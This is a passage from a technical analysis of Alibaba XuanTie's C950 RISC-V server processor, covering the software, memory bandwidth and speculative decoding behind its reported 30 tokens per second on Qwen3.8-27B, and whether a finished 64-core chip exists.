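| Attention output projection | 6,144 in, 5,120 out | Matrix engine | Reported |

RMSNorm divides the numbers in a list by the square root of their average square, which keeps their size steady from layer to layer. Rotary position encoding rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention scores reflect how far apart two tokens are. Both apply the same simple step along a row of numbers and involve no block multiplication that a matrix engine could speed up.

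The state update is the least certain entry. During decoding, the processor multiplies each state by one key and one query and then adjusts it, which is row-by-row work. During prefill, it has many tokens to process, and Yang and colleagues show how to group them into chunks so that most of the updates become matrix multiplications. They developed the method to train models faster on GPUs, but it would also suit a matrix engine.

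The projections and feed-forward networks account for most of the arithmetic in short conversations. Together with the output scores, they take about 25.6 billion multiply-adds per token, while the state updates take about 0.15 billion. The work for attention grows with the length of the text. Each stored token adds roughly 200,000 multiply-adds to the work for each new token, so at about 130,000 tokens attention needs as much arithmetic as all the fixed weights.

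The ordinary core runs the loop over the layers, looks up each token's starting numbers and chooses the next token from the final scores. In its model card, the Qwen team recommends drawing that token at random from the 20 highest-scoring candidates. Finding those 20 among 248,000 scores takes many comparisons and branches, which a general-purpose core handles well.

### When the matrix engine helps

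The processor uses each weight it loads for every token of the prompt during prefill, but for only one token during decoding. A matrix engine saves time mostly by reusing numbers, so it should speed up prefill far more than decoding.

*SMEPilot* (Chen and Chen, 2026) measured the speed of ordinary cores and matrix units, separately and together, on Arm processors. Like the C950's, these matrix units take instructions from the core's own program and share its memory. On one machine, eight ordinary cores reached 1.85 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, two matrix units reached 2.92 trillion, and all of them together reached 4.27 trillion. The cores could read 247 gigabytes per second from memory and the matrix units 224, but using both together was no faster than using the cores alone.

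Decoding with 16-bit weights takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every two bytes read. At 247 gigabytes per second, the memory can supply data for about 0.25 trillion operations per second, less than a seventh of what the ordinary cores can do. With 4-bit weights, the figure rises to about 1 trillion, which is still below the cores' limit. Faster arithmetic would not speed up this step, and Chen and Chen leave single-token decoding to the cores.

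They also keep softmax and similar functions off the matrix units. On Apple's M4 Pro, those units took 4.1 times as long as the cores to compute exponentials. The reported decoding speed is up to 3.48 times that of the cores alone. The largest gains probably come from handling several requests together, because each weight is then used for more than one token.

If the C950 behaves the same way, its matrix engine matters most for the 1.9-second wait and much less for the speed of 30 tokens per second. ITBear科技资讯 reports that the choice of path depends on the data type and shape, so XuanTie's software may well send projections to the vector unit during decoding.

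Q4_K, a common 4-bit quantization format, packs 256 weights into 144 bytes, in eight groups that each have their own scale and minimum. A processor with only standard vector instructions has to unpack the weights, multiply them and then correct the result, and this overhead can take longer than reading the weights from memory.

*Native Block-Quantized Matrix Multiplication and Explicit K/V Residency with Dual-View Access* (Wang, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) proposes extra RISC-V instructions that perform block-quantized matrix multiplication entirely in hardware. In a detailed simulation of a research processor, these instructions made matrix multiplication on average 51 times as fast as tuned vector code and increased the chip area by 13 per cent. The baseline was a small vector processor, so the C950 would gain less. But the result suggests that the 4-bit formats in the C950's matrix engine could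 help even in decoding, if its software uses them.

### The SHL operator library

To multiply matrices quickly, the program that runs a model usually calls a library of kernels, which are small routines that specialists have tuned for one operation and one type of hardware. On the C950 this library is SHL (Structure of Heterogeneous Library), which XuanTie publishes with a plain version in C and hand-written versions for XuanTie processors. According to ITBear科技资讯, SHL uses four kinds of optimization.

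**Kernel choice.** SHL has several kernels for the same operation, each suited to data of a different precision or shape. According to Alibaba's *Interface*, an initialization function checks which kernel fits before a layer runs and stores that kernel's address in the layer's description. The program then calls the kernel at that address, in the same way whether it uses vector or matrix instructions.

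**Weight reordering.** A processor reads memory fastest when it reads neighbouring numbers in sequence, so SHL rearranges the weights into the order the kernel needs them. *XuanTie C908 Accelerates AI with Software and Hardware Fusion* (Shao, 2022) describes how this worked on an older XuanTie core. The kernel loaded 16 weights and 12 inputs and multiplied each weight by each input, which gave 192 multiply-adds from 28 loaded numbers. Because a finished model's weights never change, software can reorder them once, when it loads the model.

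Every feed-forward network produces an intermediate list of 17,408 numbers per token and discards it moments later. A program can therefore reuse one memory buffer for this list in all 64 layers, which saves memory and makes the data more likely to stay in the cache.

**Division among cores.** The 17,408 outputs divide evenly among 64 cores, at 272 each. Each core then needs only its own share of the weight matrix, and the cores don't have to add their results together. They still have to wait for one another before the next step, because each output of the next multiplication depends on all 17,408 numbers.

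SHL dates from a time when XuanTie's processors mainly ran image recognition. XuanTie's public description uses MobileNet, a small network for classifying pictures, as its example and lists only 8-bit and 16-bit number formats. Shao's 2022 list of optimized operations included softmax but not RMSNorm or rotary position encoding. The August work on Qwen3.8-27B must have relied on a good deal of newer code. If the C950 ran a 4-bit version of the model, it must also have used formats missing from XuanTie's description.

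### What "natively" excludes

In March, Alibaba and the press used "natively" mainly to mean that the C950 needed no separate AI chip. Peddie (2026) explained it in *Alibaba's RISC-V CPU runs AI natively* as running AI without a separate NPU, a processor built only for neural networks. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that the new vector and matrix engines shared one address space with the CPU, so they can all access the same data in memory. By August, reports such as Carter's instead emphasized the absence of emulation and translation.

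A model can be said to run natively on the C950 if its program uses only the C950's own instructions, including XuanTie's matrix instructions, and the C950's cores and attached engines do all the arithmetic. This definition excludes emulation and binary translation, where the program consists of another processor's instructions. It also excludes offloading, where the CPU prepares the work and hands it to an accelerator, such as a GPU or an NPU, which often has its own memory and instructions.

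SHL supports both arrangements. Alibaba's *API usage* recommends that a CPU run a model layer by layer, with the program calling one kernel after another. For an NPU or a GPU, it recommends describing the whole network first and passing that description to the accelerator's driver, which may compile it into a program for the chip. The C950's matrix engine falls under the CPU recommendation because its instructions are part of the core's own program.

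The first condition is easy to meet because the leading programs for running language models are open source and developers can compile them for RISC-V or any other 64-bit processor.

Poveda Rodrigo, Ahmdi and colleagues (2025) did this in *V-Seek* with a dense model about half the size, 17 months before Alibaba's announcement. They ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits on the SG2042, a 64-core server chip with older XuanTie cores and no matrix engine, and got 2.29 tokens per second. If speed fell in proportion to model size, a 27-billion-parameter model would produce a little over one token per second, and at 4 bits it would easily have fitted in the machine's 128 gigabytes of memory. That counts as native by either condition, so the substance of Alibaba's claim is the speed.

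Software accounts for a good part of such speeds. Poveda Rodrigo and colleagues made their models roughly three times as fast without changing the hardware. They wrote a new multiplication kernel, switched compilers and stopped the operating system from moving data between parts of the memory while the model ran. They had to compile the kernel with XuanTie's version of a compiler because no other supported the chip's early vector instructions.

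### Open software for RISC-V

Software for other RISC-V processors is improving, but it started with little optimization. ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running neural networks, had kernels tuned for x86, Arm and IBM mainframes. On RISC-V, it mostly fell back to scalar code until developers contributed vector kernels in 2026, according to ONNX Runtime's *Add RISC-V Vector (RVV) support for CPU Execution Provider*.

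SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models to many users, was in a similar position. It had used general PyTorch code for attention on RISC-V machines. *Day03：SGLang RVV Attention 後端怎麼接進來* (jui_ting_chen, 2026) describes an effort to add vector kernels for this step. If a machine lacks the vector unit or the compiled kernels, the program falls back to the slower PyTorch code. SGLang's maintainers had not yet accepted the work in early August 2026, two weeks before Alibaba's announcement.

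*Day10：SGLang RVV 和 TorchInductor RVV 複習日* (jui_ting_chen, 2026) describes a division of work close to the one ITBear reports for the C950. It covers kernels for projections, RMSNorm, rotary position encoding and attention, with separate versions for one token and for several. The program arranges the weights in groups of 32 outputs and also keeps a copy in the original order in case it has to fall back. For Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits, a second copy would take up to about 50 gigabytes. The overview includes no kernel for Gated DeltaNet, which makes up three quarters of Qwen3.8-27B's layers.

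These kernels use only standard vector instructions, so they should work on the C950 and on competing processors, but they leave the C950's matrix engine idle. This should mainly slow prefill, the processing of the prompt. *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (2026) compared the SG2044, a RISC-V successor to the SG2042, with server processors from Nvidia and Intel on a 20-billion-parameter model. The SG2044 was far behind in processing prompts, but the gap narrowed in writing answers, and in some configurations it overtook the Intel processor.

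Private matrix instructions can make a model run much faster, but they make users dependent on the manufacturer. In *Benchmarking llama.cpp on SpacemiT K3*, Verachten (2026) tested a chip with eight general-purpose cores and eight cores for AI. On the AI cores, a small model processed prompts 45 times as fast with SpacemiT's own build of llama.cpp as with a standard one. But SpacemiT's build failed to load Qwen3.5, the family on which Qwen3.8 is based, because it did not support the architecture. Verachten could not build a newer version because the necessary compiler was not public. The standard build ran Qwen3.5 on the general-purpose cores.

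XuanTie avoided this problem in August by adapting its software within days of the model's release. To run next year's models at full speed, C950 customers will need XuanTie to keep adapting its software or to publish enough of its tools for others to do so.

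## What the reported speeds imply

Alibaba reported 30 tokens per second and a first token within 1.9 seconds, but did not give the settings for either figure. The size of Qwen3.8-27B is public, so the decoding speed gives a minimum for the memory bandwidth, and the wait for the first token gives a maximum for the prompt length. The bandwidth requirements and prompt lengths below are calculated from public figures, not reported by Alibaba.

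### The bandwidth needed for 30 tokens per second

The need to read nearly all of the parameters for each token limits the speed of ordinary decoding:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

The model's 27.8 billion parameters take up 55.56 gigabytes at 16 bits each, according to ISIRO's *Qwen3.8-27B TIC*, a losslessly compressed version of the model. A chip needs a bandwidth of about 1,670 gigabytes per second to read them all 30 times per second. Storing the parameters in fewer bits reduces the required bandwidth in proportion.

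| Version of the model | Data read per token | Bandwidth for 30 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 55.6 GB | 1,670 GB/s |
| 8 bits | 27.8 GB | 830 GB/s |
| 4 bits, in theory | 13.9 GB | 420 GB/s |
| 4 bits, typical file | 17 GB | 510 GB/s |

The last row is the more realistic of the two 4-bit figures, although versions labelled "4-bit" vary in size. *Day 14｜Qwen3.8-27B 與 Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 加碼實測* (ivanusto, 2026) reports tests of three 4-bit versions of this model, with sizes of 15.57, 17.77 and 25.96 gigabytes. At 30 tokens per second, they would need about 470, 530 and 780 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

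For a short text conversation, all these figures are up to 8 per cent too high, because the processor skips the part of the model that handles images and looks up only one row in the table of input tokens. For a long conversation they are too low, because the processor also has to read the KV cache for every new token. At 16 bits, the cache for 10,000 tokens adds about 0.7 gigabytes to each read.

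Real machines get fairly close to the calculated maximum speed. ivanusto tested five versions of the model, from 15.57 to 54.66 gigabytes, on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with a memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second. They decoded at 77 to 93 per cent of the maximum. If a C950 chip did equally well, it would need memory rated at about 550 to 660 gigabytes per second to run the 17-gigabyte version at the reported speed.

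### What server memory can deliver

The C950 design doesn't determine the memory bandwidth, because the licensee chooses the memory controllers. Large server processors now typically have twelve memory channels. With DDR5-6400, a common type of server memory, each channel transfers 8 bytes at a time, 6.4 billion times per second, so twelve channels deliver 614 gigabytes per second. MRDIMMs, server modules that read from two groups of memory chips at once, make 8.8 billion transfers per second, so twelve channels deliver 845 gigabytes per second. A newer generation of MRDIMMs makes 12.8 billion transfers per second, which raises the total to 1,229 gigabytes per second.

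None of these is enough for ordinary decoding at 16 bits. At 8 bits, the chip would have to use 99 per cent of the bandwidth of the slower MRDIMMs, more than ivanusto achieved in any test, so in practice it would need the newer ones. A typical 4-bit file requires 83 per cent of what twelve channels of DDR5-6400 can deliver, which is demanding but realistic. If the C950 produced its 30 tokens per second by ordinary decoding in a single conversation, it most likely ran a roughly 4-bit version. 钟's comparison with graphics cards of 16 to 24 gigabytes also suggests this, though it may only be a journalist's rule of thumb.

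A 4-bit version need not be much worse than the original. ivanusto measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Compared with the 16-bit version, the 17.77-gigabyte version had 0.5 per cent higher perplexity in English and 0.8 per cent higher in Chinese. The 25.96-gigabyte version, in Nvidia's NVFP4 format, had 4.6 and 9.3 per cent higher perplexity despite its larger size. The C950's matrix engine reportedly supports MXFP4, which is similar to NVFP4, so the loss of accuracy would depend heavily on the format XuanTie chose.

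钟 also reports that the C950 has more than four times the memory bandwidth of the older C920. This is hard to convert to an absolute figure because the C920, like the C950, is a core design, and its bandwidth depends on the chip around it. *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* measured 107 gigabytes per second on the SG2044, whose 64 cores are a later version of the C920. Four times that is 428 gigabytes per second, enough for 25 tokens per second with a 17-gigabyte file. The SG2042, which has the original C920 cores, has about half the SG2044's bandwidth, so four times its figure would be only about 214 gigabytes per second, or less than 13 tokens per second. The comparison could also refer to a single core, in which case it would not show the whole chip's bandwidth.

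### Speculative decoding

The limit assumes that each run of the model produces one token. Speculative decoding can raise it by producing several tokens per run. A small draft model, or an extra component of the main model, guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks the guesses together in one run, much as it processes a prompt during prefill, so the processor reads the parameters only once for all of them.

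Suppose the answer so far is "The capital" and the draft continues with "of Australia has". The main model checks these three guesses in one run. Its predictions match the first two, but its third is "is" instead of "has". The program keeps "of" and "Australia" and adds "is", so one run produces three tokens. If the first guess had been wrong, the run would still have produced one token, as in ordinary decoding. The main model determines every token, so the answers are as good as without the draft.

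Qwen3.8-27B has such a component built in, a multi-token prediction head. The Qwen team's model card describes it as "trained with multiple steps", meaning it learned to predict more than one token ahead. Alauda's *Qwen3.6-27B (W8A8)*, a deployment guide for the previous model, reports that the head in that model yields about three tokens per run.

The gain in speed is smaller than the number of tokens per run, because drafting and checking also take time. LMSYS found that with a prediction head, the 2.4-trillion-parameter model produced 3.3 tokens per run and each user's answers were 2.33 times as fast. ivanusto got almost the same gain on the 27-billion-parameter model with a separate draft model that guesses seven tokens at a time, going from 10.66 to 24.98 tokens per second on the same computer. With ordinary decoding, the higher speed would have required reading 581 gigabytes per second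 from memory, more than twice what the machine can deliver.

A gain of 2.33 times changes the picture for the C950 considerably.

| Version of the model | Ordinary decoding | With a 2.33-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,670 GB/s | 720 GB/s |
| 8 bits | 830 GB/s | 360 GB/s |
| 4 bits, typical file | 510 GB/s | 220 GB/s |

An 8-bit version would now run comfortably on twelve channels of DDR5-6400, and even a 16-bit version would be possible with the slower MRDIMMs. The 4-bit version would need roughly the 214 gigabytes per second estimated from the SG2042 comparison. The case for a 4-bit model therefore depends on whether the C950 used ordinary decoding. ITBear科技资讯 mentions neither speculative decoding nor the prediction head in its account of the software.

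The C950 would have enough computing power for the method. If the head guesses three tokens, the main model processes four tokens per run, and generating 30 tokens per second takes about 13 runs per second. This requires roughly 3 trillion operations per second, less than half the reported peak of one matrix engine. The method would also give the matrix engine more work during decoding, since each parameter is used for several tokens per run.

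The software is harder because checking a wrong guess irreversibly changes the state of the Gated DeltaNet layers. LMSYS solved this by recording the inputs during the check. After the check, the program returns to the last confirmed state and repeats the updates only for the correctly guessed tokens. XuanTie would have needed something similar within four days of the model's release, unless it could build on its work on older Qwen models with the same mixture of layers.

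### One conversation or several

A processor serving several users at once can also use each read of the parameters to generate a token for every user. If the 30 tokens per second were the total for four conversations, each user would get 7.5 tokens per second. The processor would then read the parameters only 7.5 times per second, which takes about 420 gigabytes per second even at 16 bits per parameter.

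A system's total speed can be much higher than the speed each user gets. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide to running the model at home, includes a test on one Nvidia B200, a data-centre GPU. A single user of the 16-bit model got 89.8 tokens per second. With eight users, the total was 649.4 tokens per second, and each user got 81.2. Mistaking that total for one user's speed would overstate it eightfold.

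ITBear calls the 30 tokens per second a "decoding speed" (解码速度), which suggests but doesn't guarantee that it is the speed for a single conversation. It calls the larger model's 7.2 tokens per second "throughput" (吞吐量), which engineers often use to mean the total across all users. The difference may be deliberate, or the writer may have wanted to avoid repeating a word.

### The 2.4-trillion-parameter model as a check

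Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B reportedly ran about a quarter as fast as Qwen3.8-27B on the same hardware, which looks implausible at first because the larger model is 86 times the size.

Its mixture-of-experts design explains this. According to LMSYS, each such layer contains 512 experts, which are separate feed-forward networks, and one more that every token uses. Each token also uses ten of the 512, so the processor reads only the 95 billion active parameters per token.

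At 7.2 tokens per second, this comes to 684 billion parameters per second. The smaller model, at 30 tokens per second, requires 834 billion. The two rates differ by less than a fifth, as one would expect if memory bandwidth limited both models and both stored their parameters at the same precision. The larger model also has to select experts and fetch them from scattered places in memory, which could explain its slightly lower rate.

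The agreement makes the two figures more credible as a pair but doesn't independently confirm them, because a simulation with a fixed memory bandwidth would produce the same pattern as a finished chip.

The larger model also needs far more memory, because all its experts have to be available even though each token uses only a few. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, it takes 1.2 terabytes. Unsloth gives 2.6 terabytes for an 8-bit version and 4.9 for the 16-bit original. With one module per channel, a twelve-channel server could hold the 4-bit version in 128-gigabyte modules (1.5 terabytes in total). The 8-bit version would need 256-gigabyte modules, which are much more expensive, and ordinary decoding would require 684 gigabytes per second, more than twelve channels of DDR5-6400 can deliver.

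XuanTie most likely used a 4-bit version here too. vLLM, an open-source project for serving language models, announced a version of the larger model in a suitable 4-bit format, MXFP4, on the day the model was released. But smaller versions exist, and Unsloth's smallest is 397 gigabytes, at little more than 1 bit per parameter. If XuanTie used that one, the larger model needed only about a third of the bandwidth calculated for 4 bits, and the close match with the smaller model would be a coincidence.

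The larger model's memory requirement also makes it unlikely that high-bandwidth memory explains the 30 tokens per second. Some processors carry this memory, which is the kind found on AI accelerators, and it could supply even the 1,670 gigabytes per second needed at 16 bits. But eight stacks of it on a current Nvidia GPU hold only 288 gigabytes, too little for any of these versions of the larger model. If both models ran on the same hardware, it almost certainly had ordinary memory modules.

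The comparison also weakly suggests that XuanTie did not use speculative decoding. A dense model uses the same parameters to check every guessed token, but a mixture-of-experts model may choose different experts for each one. To check four tokens, the processor might have to read up to 40 experts per layer instead of ten. On a chip limited by memory bandwidth, speculative decoding should therefore help the dense model much more. If XuanTie had used it, the 27-billion-parameter model should have had a clear advantage in parameters per second, perhaps twofold, but its advantage was only 22 per cent. This argument fails if the two models ran at different precisions or if the 7.2 tokens per second are a total for several users.

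### The time to first token

Prefill speed is usually limited by how fast the processor can do arithmetic. For each token of the prompt, the processor performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 56 billion operations. The longest prompt it can process in 1.9 seconds, in tokens, is 1.9 times its speed in operations per second, divided by 56 billion.

The matrix engine has a reported peak of 8 TOPS, but the number of engines in the 64-core chip is unknown, so the table covers three possibilities.

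| Matrix engines | Combined peak | Longest prompt in 1.9 seconds at peak | At half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (one per core) | 512 TOPS | 17,500 tokens | 8,700 tokens |
| 8 (one per cluster) | 64 TOPS | 2,200 tokens | 1,100 tokens |
| 1 | 8 TOPS | 270 tokens | 140 tokens |

The last column is closer to what a real program might achieve, but could still be optimistic. If the 8 TOPS refer to 4-bit numbers, the peak at 8 bits is probably half as high. This lower peak matters even for a 4-bit model, because software often stores the parameters in 4 bits but multiplies them with intermediate results of 8 or 16 bits.

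Attention also makes each token of a long prompt slower to process. In ivanusto's tests, prefill slowed from 1,458 tokens per second on a 7,874-token prompt to 935 on a 121,405-token prompt.

At the other extreme, a short prompt needs no special hardware at all. A processor that decodes 30 tokens per second could also feed in the prompt one token at a time at the same speed. In 1.9 seconds it would get through 57 tokens, or two to three sentences. (With speculative decoding, the underlying speed would be lower and the prompt shorter still.)

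The reported wait could therefore be for a prompt of 57 tokens or one of 17,500, about 13,000 English words. It would be no achievement for the shorter prompt but remarkable for the longer one. For comparison, Alauda reports an average wait of 4.0 seconds for the previous 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, with prompts of about 17,500 tokens.

On ivanusto's computer, the time to first token was 5.4 seconds for the shortest of four prompts and 130 seconds for the longest. The machine and the model were the same, so an advertiser could quote either number as the machine's time to first token.

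Prompt length matters especially for programming and agents, the uses that ITBear emphasizes. An agent's prompt may include source files, the results of earlier steps and descriptions of the tools it can use. A prompt of 33,000 tokens would take at least 3.6 seconds to process with 64 engines at full speed, and at least 29 seconds with eight. Software can shorten later waits by reusing the results for unchanged parts of the prompt, but it has to process the first request in full.

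According to the model card, Qwen3.8 writes out its reasoning before the final response unless the user switches this off. At 30 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 33 seconds. Someone who asks a difficult question with the default settings could therefore wait half a minute or more for the answer, even if the first token of reasoning appears within 1.9 seconds.

### The missing settings

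Ordinary benchmark reports contain most of the information that is missing here. On a forum run by Ampere, which makes Arm server processors, lu_zero (2026) posted a test of an earlier Qwen model. The standard test program's output included the quantization format, the file size of 18.32 gibibytes (19.7 gigabytes), the thread count of 96, the prompt length of 2,048 tokens, the output length of 256 tokens and the variation between runs. With these details, another user could suggest trying about 32 threads, because too many would run into the memory limit.

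ITBear gives the C950's core count and the two speeds. The file size, the number of simultaneous users and the average number of tokens per run would be enough to calculate the bandwidth the chip actually used. The test prompts would matter too, because drafts are right more often in predictable text, such as routine program code. The prompt length alone would be enough to convert the 1.9 seconds into a prefill speed, which would give a minimum for the number of matrix engines.

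## Whether a finished C950 exists and who makes it

Alibaba has not said which machine produced the speeds it reported, and it may not have had a finished C950 chip in August. Engineers can estimate a processor's speed years before anyone can buy one, but how reliable the estimate is depends on how complete the design was at the time.

### From design to server

A processor begins as a written description of its circuits in a specialized language. C950 licensees receive this description, and several stages remain before a server can go on sale.

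| Stage | What exists | What "30 tokens per second" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A description of the circuits | A calculation from the planned clock speed and memory |
| Simulation | Software that imitates the circuits tick by tick | A projection from a small part of the model's work |
| FPGA emulation | Reprogrammable chips that imitate the design | A count of clock ticks, converted to the planned clock speed |
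| Test chip | A few real chips, often with fewer cores | A measurement, perhaps scaled up to 64 cores |
| Production chip | The complete chip, at first only as samples | A measurement in the maker's own laboratory |
| Server on sale | A machine that anyone can buy | A measurement that outsiders can repeat |

Simulation can be exact but is extremely slow. Software that imitates every circuit of a large processor might simulate 1,000 clock cycles per second. At 3.2 GHz and 30 tokens per second, the C950 would take 107 million cycles per token, so simulating one token would take about 30 hours. Engineers therefore simulate a small piece of the work, such as one layer of the model, and multiply to estimate the total.

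An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a new configuration. An FPGA version of a large core might run at 50 MHz, a sixty-fourth of the C950's top speed. Generating a token would then take about two seconds, which is fast enough to start Linux and try out a complete model. Researchers often test designs this way. *Porting and Benchmarking Chapel on Emerging RISC-V Hardware* (2026) mentions two groups that tested supercomputing programs on RISC-V designs with FireSim, a system for FPGA emulation.

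Converting such results to full speed is risky, especially for language models, because the memory on an FPGA board doesn't slow down along with the cores. If the memory delivers 20 gigabytes per second to cores running at 50 MHz, scaling everything up to 3.2 GHz implies 1,280 gigabytes per second, which exceeds what twelve channels of the newest server memory modules can supply. A careless conversion could therefore make decoding look several times as fast as it would be on a real chip. Careful emulation, including FireSim's, delays the memory to match the slower cores.

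After emulation, designers send the final layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. This step is called tape-out, and the first chips come back some months later.

Outsiders can learn much more from a finished machine. *Monte Cimone v3* (Venieri, Manoni et al., 2026) reports the speed, memory performance and power consumption of a server with the XuanTie-based SG2044. The server performed 3.08 billion calculations per second per watt, in the range of Intel and Arm servers. A single SG2044 core was more than twice as fast as a core in the older SG2042. Chips from the same core family can therefore perform very differently, so one C950 chip's speeds may not hold for another licensee's chip.

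### Evidence of a working chip

In March, Alibaba said it had "verified" the C950 on a 5-nanometre process, according to TrendForce. This could mean that a test chip worked, although the usual term for that is "silicon-proven". It could also mean that design software had laid out the circuits for such a process and calculated that they would run at 3.2 GHz.

Most press coverage did not make this distinction, so its wording is not evidence of a finished chip. CnTechPost wrote that the C950 "is built on a 5nm process", and Sharwood (2026) called it a "new server chip". Bloomberg Law used "chip design" in its headline but "a new chip" in its first sentence.

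Nick Brown, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, provides better evidence. According to Huanqiu, he was one of the first users internationally to try the C950. He presented his results at the March launch and called it the first RISC-V processor to match mainstream server products. He is well qualified to judge, because his paper *Is RISC-V ready for High Performance Computing?* (Brown, 2025) was the first published study of the SG2044 for supercomputing work. But the launch was Alibaba's own event, and Huanqiu reports neither his figures nor the hardware he used, which could have been a test chip or an FPGA system.

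Huanqiu also reported that the C950 was more than 30 per cent faster than some mainstream products in cloud networking and storage, and that it did well with databases and web servers. Such programs need a full operating system, so these results probably did not come from ordinary simulation, though they could have come from FPGA emulation.

The August reports add the word "measured" (实测). ITBear科技资讯 used it only in saying that the optimized system stays stable in complex tasks. Two days later, 钟 used it for the figures of 30 tokens per second and 1.9 seconds. Even if the word came from Alibaba, it would not prove that a finished C950 exists, because engineers also take measurements on FPGA systems and test chips.

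The sources also describe the core count differently. NYU Shanghai, citing the Chinese trade outlet JiWei, describes the speeds as those of a 64-core "target configuration", which would suggest they are projections for a planned chip. ITBear says only "in a 64-core configuration" (在64核配置下). The word "target" may come from JiWei's report or from the translation, so it is weak evidence that the chip is still planned. 钟 writes that the chip "has" 64 cores, which suggests a finished chip.

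ITBear reported that the larger model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, ran at 7.2 tokens per second "on the same hardware" (相同硬件). Even the smallest version of that model needs 397 gigabytes, more memory than FPGA boards and small test chips usually have. If XuanTie ran the complete model, it must have had something close to a finished server chip, with many memory channels. Otherwise the 7.2 figure is a projection, and the figure of 30 tokens per second may well be one too.

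The speed of development is also weak evidence that the team used a real C950 chip. The team tuned its software within four days of the model's release, which would have been harder on an FPGA system at 50 MHz, where a 300-token answer would take more than ten minutes. But the team had already adapted earlier Qwen models and could have done much of the work before the release.

XuanTie therefore probably has C950 silicon of some kind. Whether it had a complete 64-core chip in August is much less certain.

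### Servers expected in 2027

On 19 October, Meng Jianyi, DAMO Academy's chief scientist, spoke at the RISC-V China Summit in Shenzhen. 网易 reported that he expected server products based on the C950 to appear the following year. The Chinese verb (亮相) means to make a public debut, so a demonstration at a trade fair would fulfil the forecast. 网易 did not name a partner or give a price or quantity.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no announced C950 chip from any licensee and no published independent test. The C950A, which TechNode expects by the end of 2027, is a separate processor for cars, so its release would not mean that C950 servers were on sale.

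A C950 server in 2027 would be quick by industry standards, coming 9 to 21 months after the launch. SiFive, an American firm that also licenses RISC-V designs, presented its P870 core in 2023. According to 网易, BigSky, a server with 32 of these cores, went into limited deployment about three years later, in August 2026, so that developers could adapt software and test the system. XuanTie's C910 took four years to reach customers' machines. A C950 server in 2027 is plausible only if Alibaba or a licensee began work on a chip well before March 2026.

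Researchers outside Alibaba were still working with much older XuanTie cores in the month of the announcement. In *Great Expectations*, Nassyr, Chawla and colleagues (2026) set out to test the latest hardware with version 1.0 of the RISC-V vector extension. The only XuanTie core they tested was the SG2044's version of the C920, not the newer C930, which Alibaba launched in 2025.

### What "5nm" means and where the TSMC claim comes from

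Chip makers once named each manufacturing generation after a length on the chip, such as that of a transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off. The names are now only labels, and no important part of a 5-nanometre chip measures 5 nanometres. Neighbouring gates are about 50 nanometres apart. "5-nanometre" now refers to a generation of processes that fit more than a hundred million transistors into a square millimetre.

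TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has produced 5-nanometre chips in volume since 2020 and has introduced two newer generations. Samsung also has a 5-nanometre process, with somewhat different dimensions, so the "5-nanometre" label doesn't identify the manufacturer. The choice of manufacturer affects the performance claims, because engineers would have to redo the chip's physical layout for another foundry's process and might not reach 3.2 GHz.

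Alibaba did not name a foundry in March. Reuters' *Alibaba's 5-nm Agentic AI Chip Unveiled As World's Most Powerful RISC-VCPU* (2026) refers to "an undisclosed fab" (chip factory). The link to TSMC comes from unnamed sources who, according to TrendForce, told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that TSMC may produce the chip. TrendForce's headline, "Reportedly Made by TSMC", was slightly firmer.

By August, reports had dropped Nikkei's "may". 钟 wrote that the C950 uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and Carter called it a processor "built on TSMC's 5nm process". Neither gives a source, and Alibaba does not appear to have confirmed the process in the meantime. The two reports most likely repeat Nikkei's information.

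TSMC is still a reasonable guess, given its share of the foundry market. US rules on what foreign foundries may make for Chinese firms would also give Alibaba a reason not to name its supplier. But the guess may apply only to a test chip. Licensees that build their own C950 chips choose their own foundries, so different chips could come from different manufacturers. TrendForce reported that analysts interviewed by CNBC expected limited manufacturing capacity to hold back production.

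### Whether the C950 was first

Whether the C950 was a first, as 钟 and Carter wrote, depends largely on what counts as a RISC-V processor.

ITBear reported in the same item that Jiangyuan's D20 and Rockchip's RK1828, which contain XuanTie cores, already ran Qwen3.8-27B efficiently. Forlinx's *RK1820/RK1828 AI Accelerator Development Guide* describes the RK1828 as an accelerator card that works under a host chip, with memory stacked directly on the arithmetic hardware, so it can't run a computer by itself. On Forlinx's board, the host is a Rockchip chip with Arm cores, so the main program runs on Arm rather than RISC-V.

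The RK1828 reportedly has 5 gigabytes of stacked memory. A typical 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B takes 17 gigabytes, so running it would require four of these chips or storing much of the model in the host's memory. ITBear does not say how many chips the test used. The D20 also appears to be an AI accelerator, so neither chip is a direct competitor for a record among general-purpose processors.

If accelerators with RISC-V cores do count, others were running large language models before the C950. Tenstorrent, a Canadian-founded chip company, builds AI accelerators that contain many small RISC-V cores, and its newer Blackhole chip also includes the SiFive cores that Nassyr and colleagues tested. Systems with several of Tenstorrent's older chips were running 70-billion-parameter Llama models in 2024.

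Even with accelerators excluded, Alibaba's own statements from March weaken its case. Huanqiu reported then that XuanTie's new vector and matrix engines, working with its processors, "smoothly" ran Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek V3-671B. It called this the first time any CPU had natively supported models with more than a hundred billion parameters. That was wrong if taken literally, since people had run DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models on AMD server processors without a GPU in early 2025. Alibaba may have meant only RISC-V processors.

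Both March models are mixture-of-experts models, which use about 22 and 37 billion parameters per token. Qwen3.8-27B uses 27 billion, so it falls between them in how much data the processor must read per token. It also needs far less memory than either. If the C950 really ran both smoothly in March, the August model was no harder for it to run.

The remaining, narrower claim is a speed record for a dense model on a RISC-V server processor. The reported 30 tokens per second is far above what Poveda Rodrigo and colleagues got on the SG2042, and no faster result on such a processor seems to be public. But even this claim holds only if XuanTie ran the model on a working 64-core chip, because a projected speed would not be a record.

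## Running the model locally: the C950 beside GPUs and other processors

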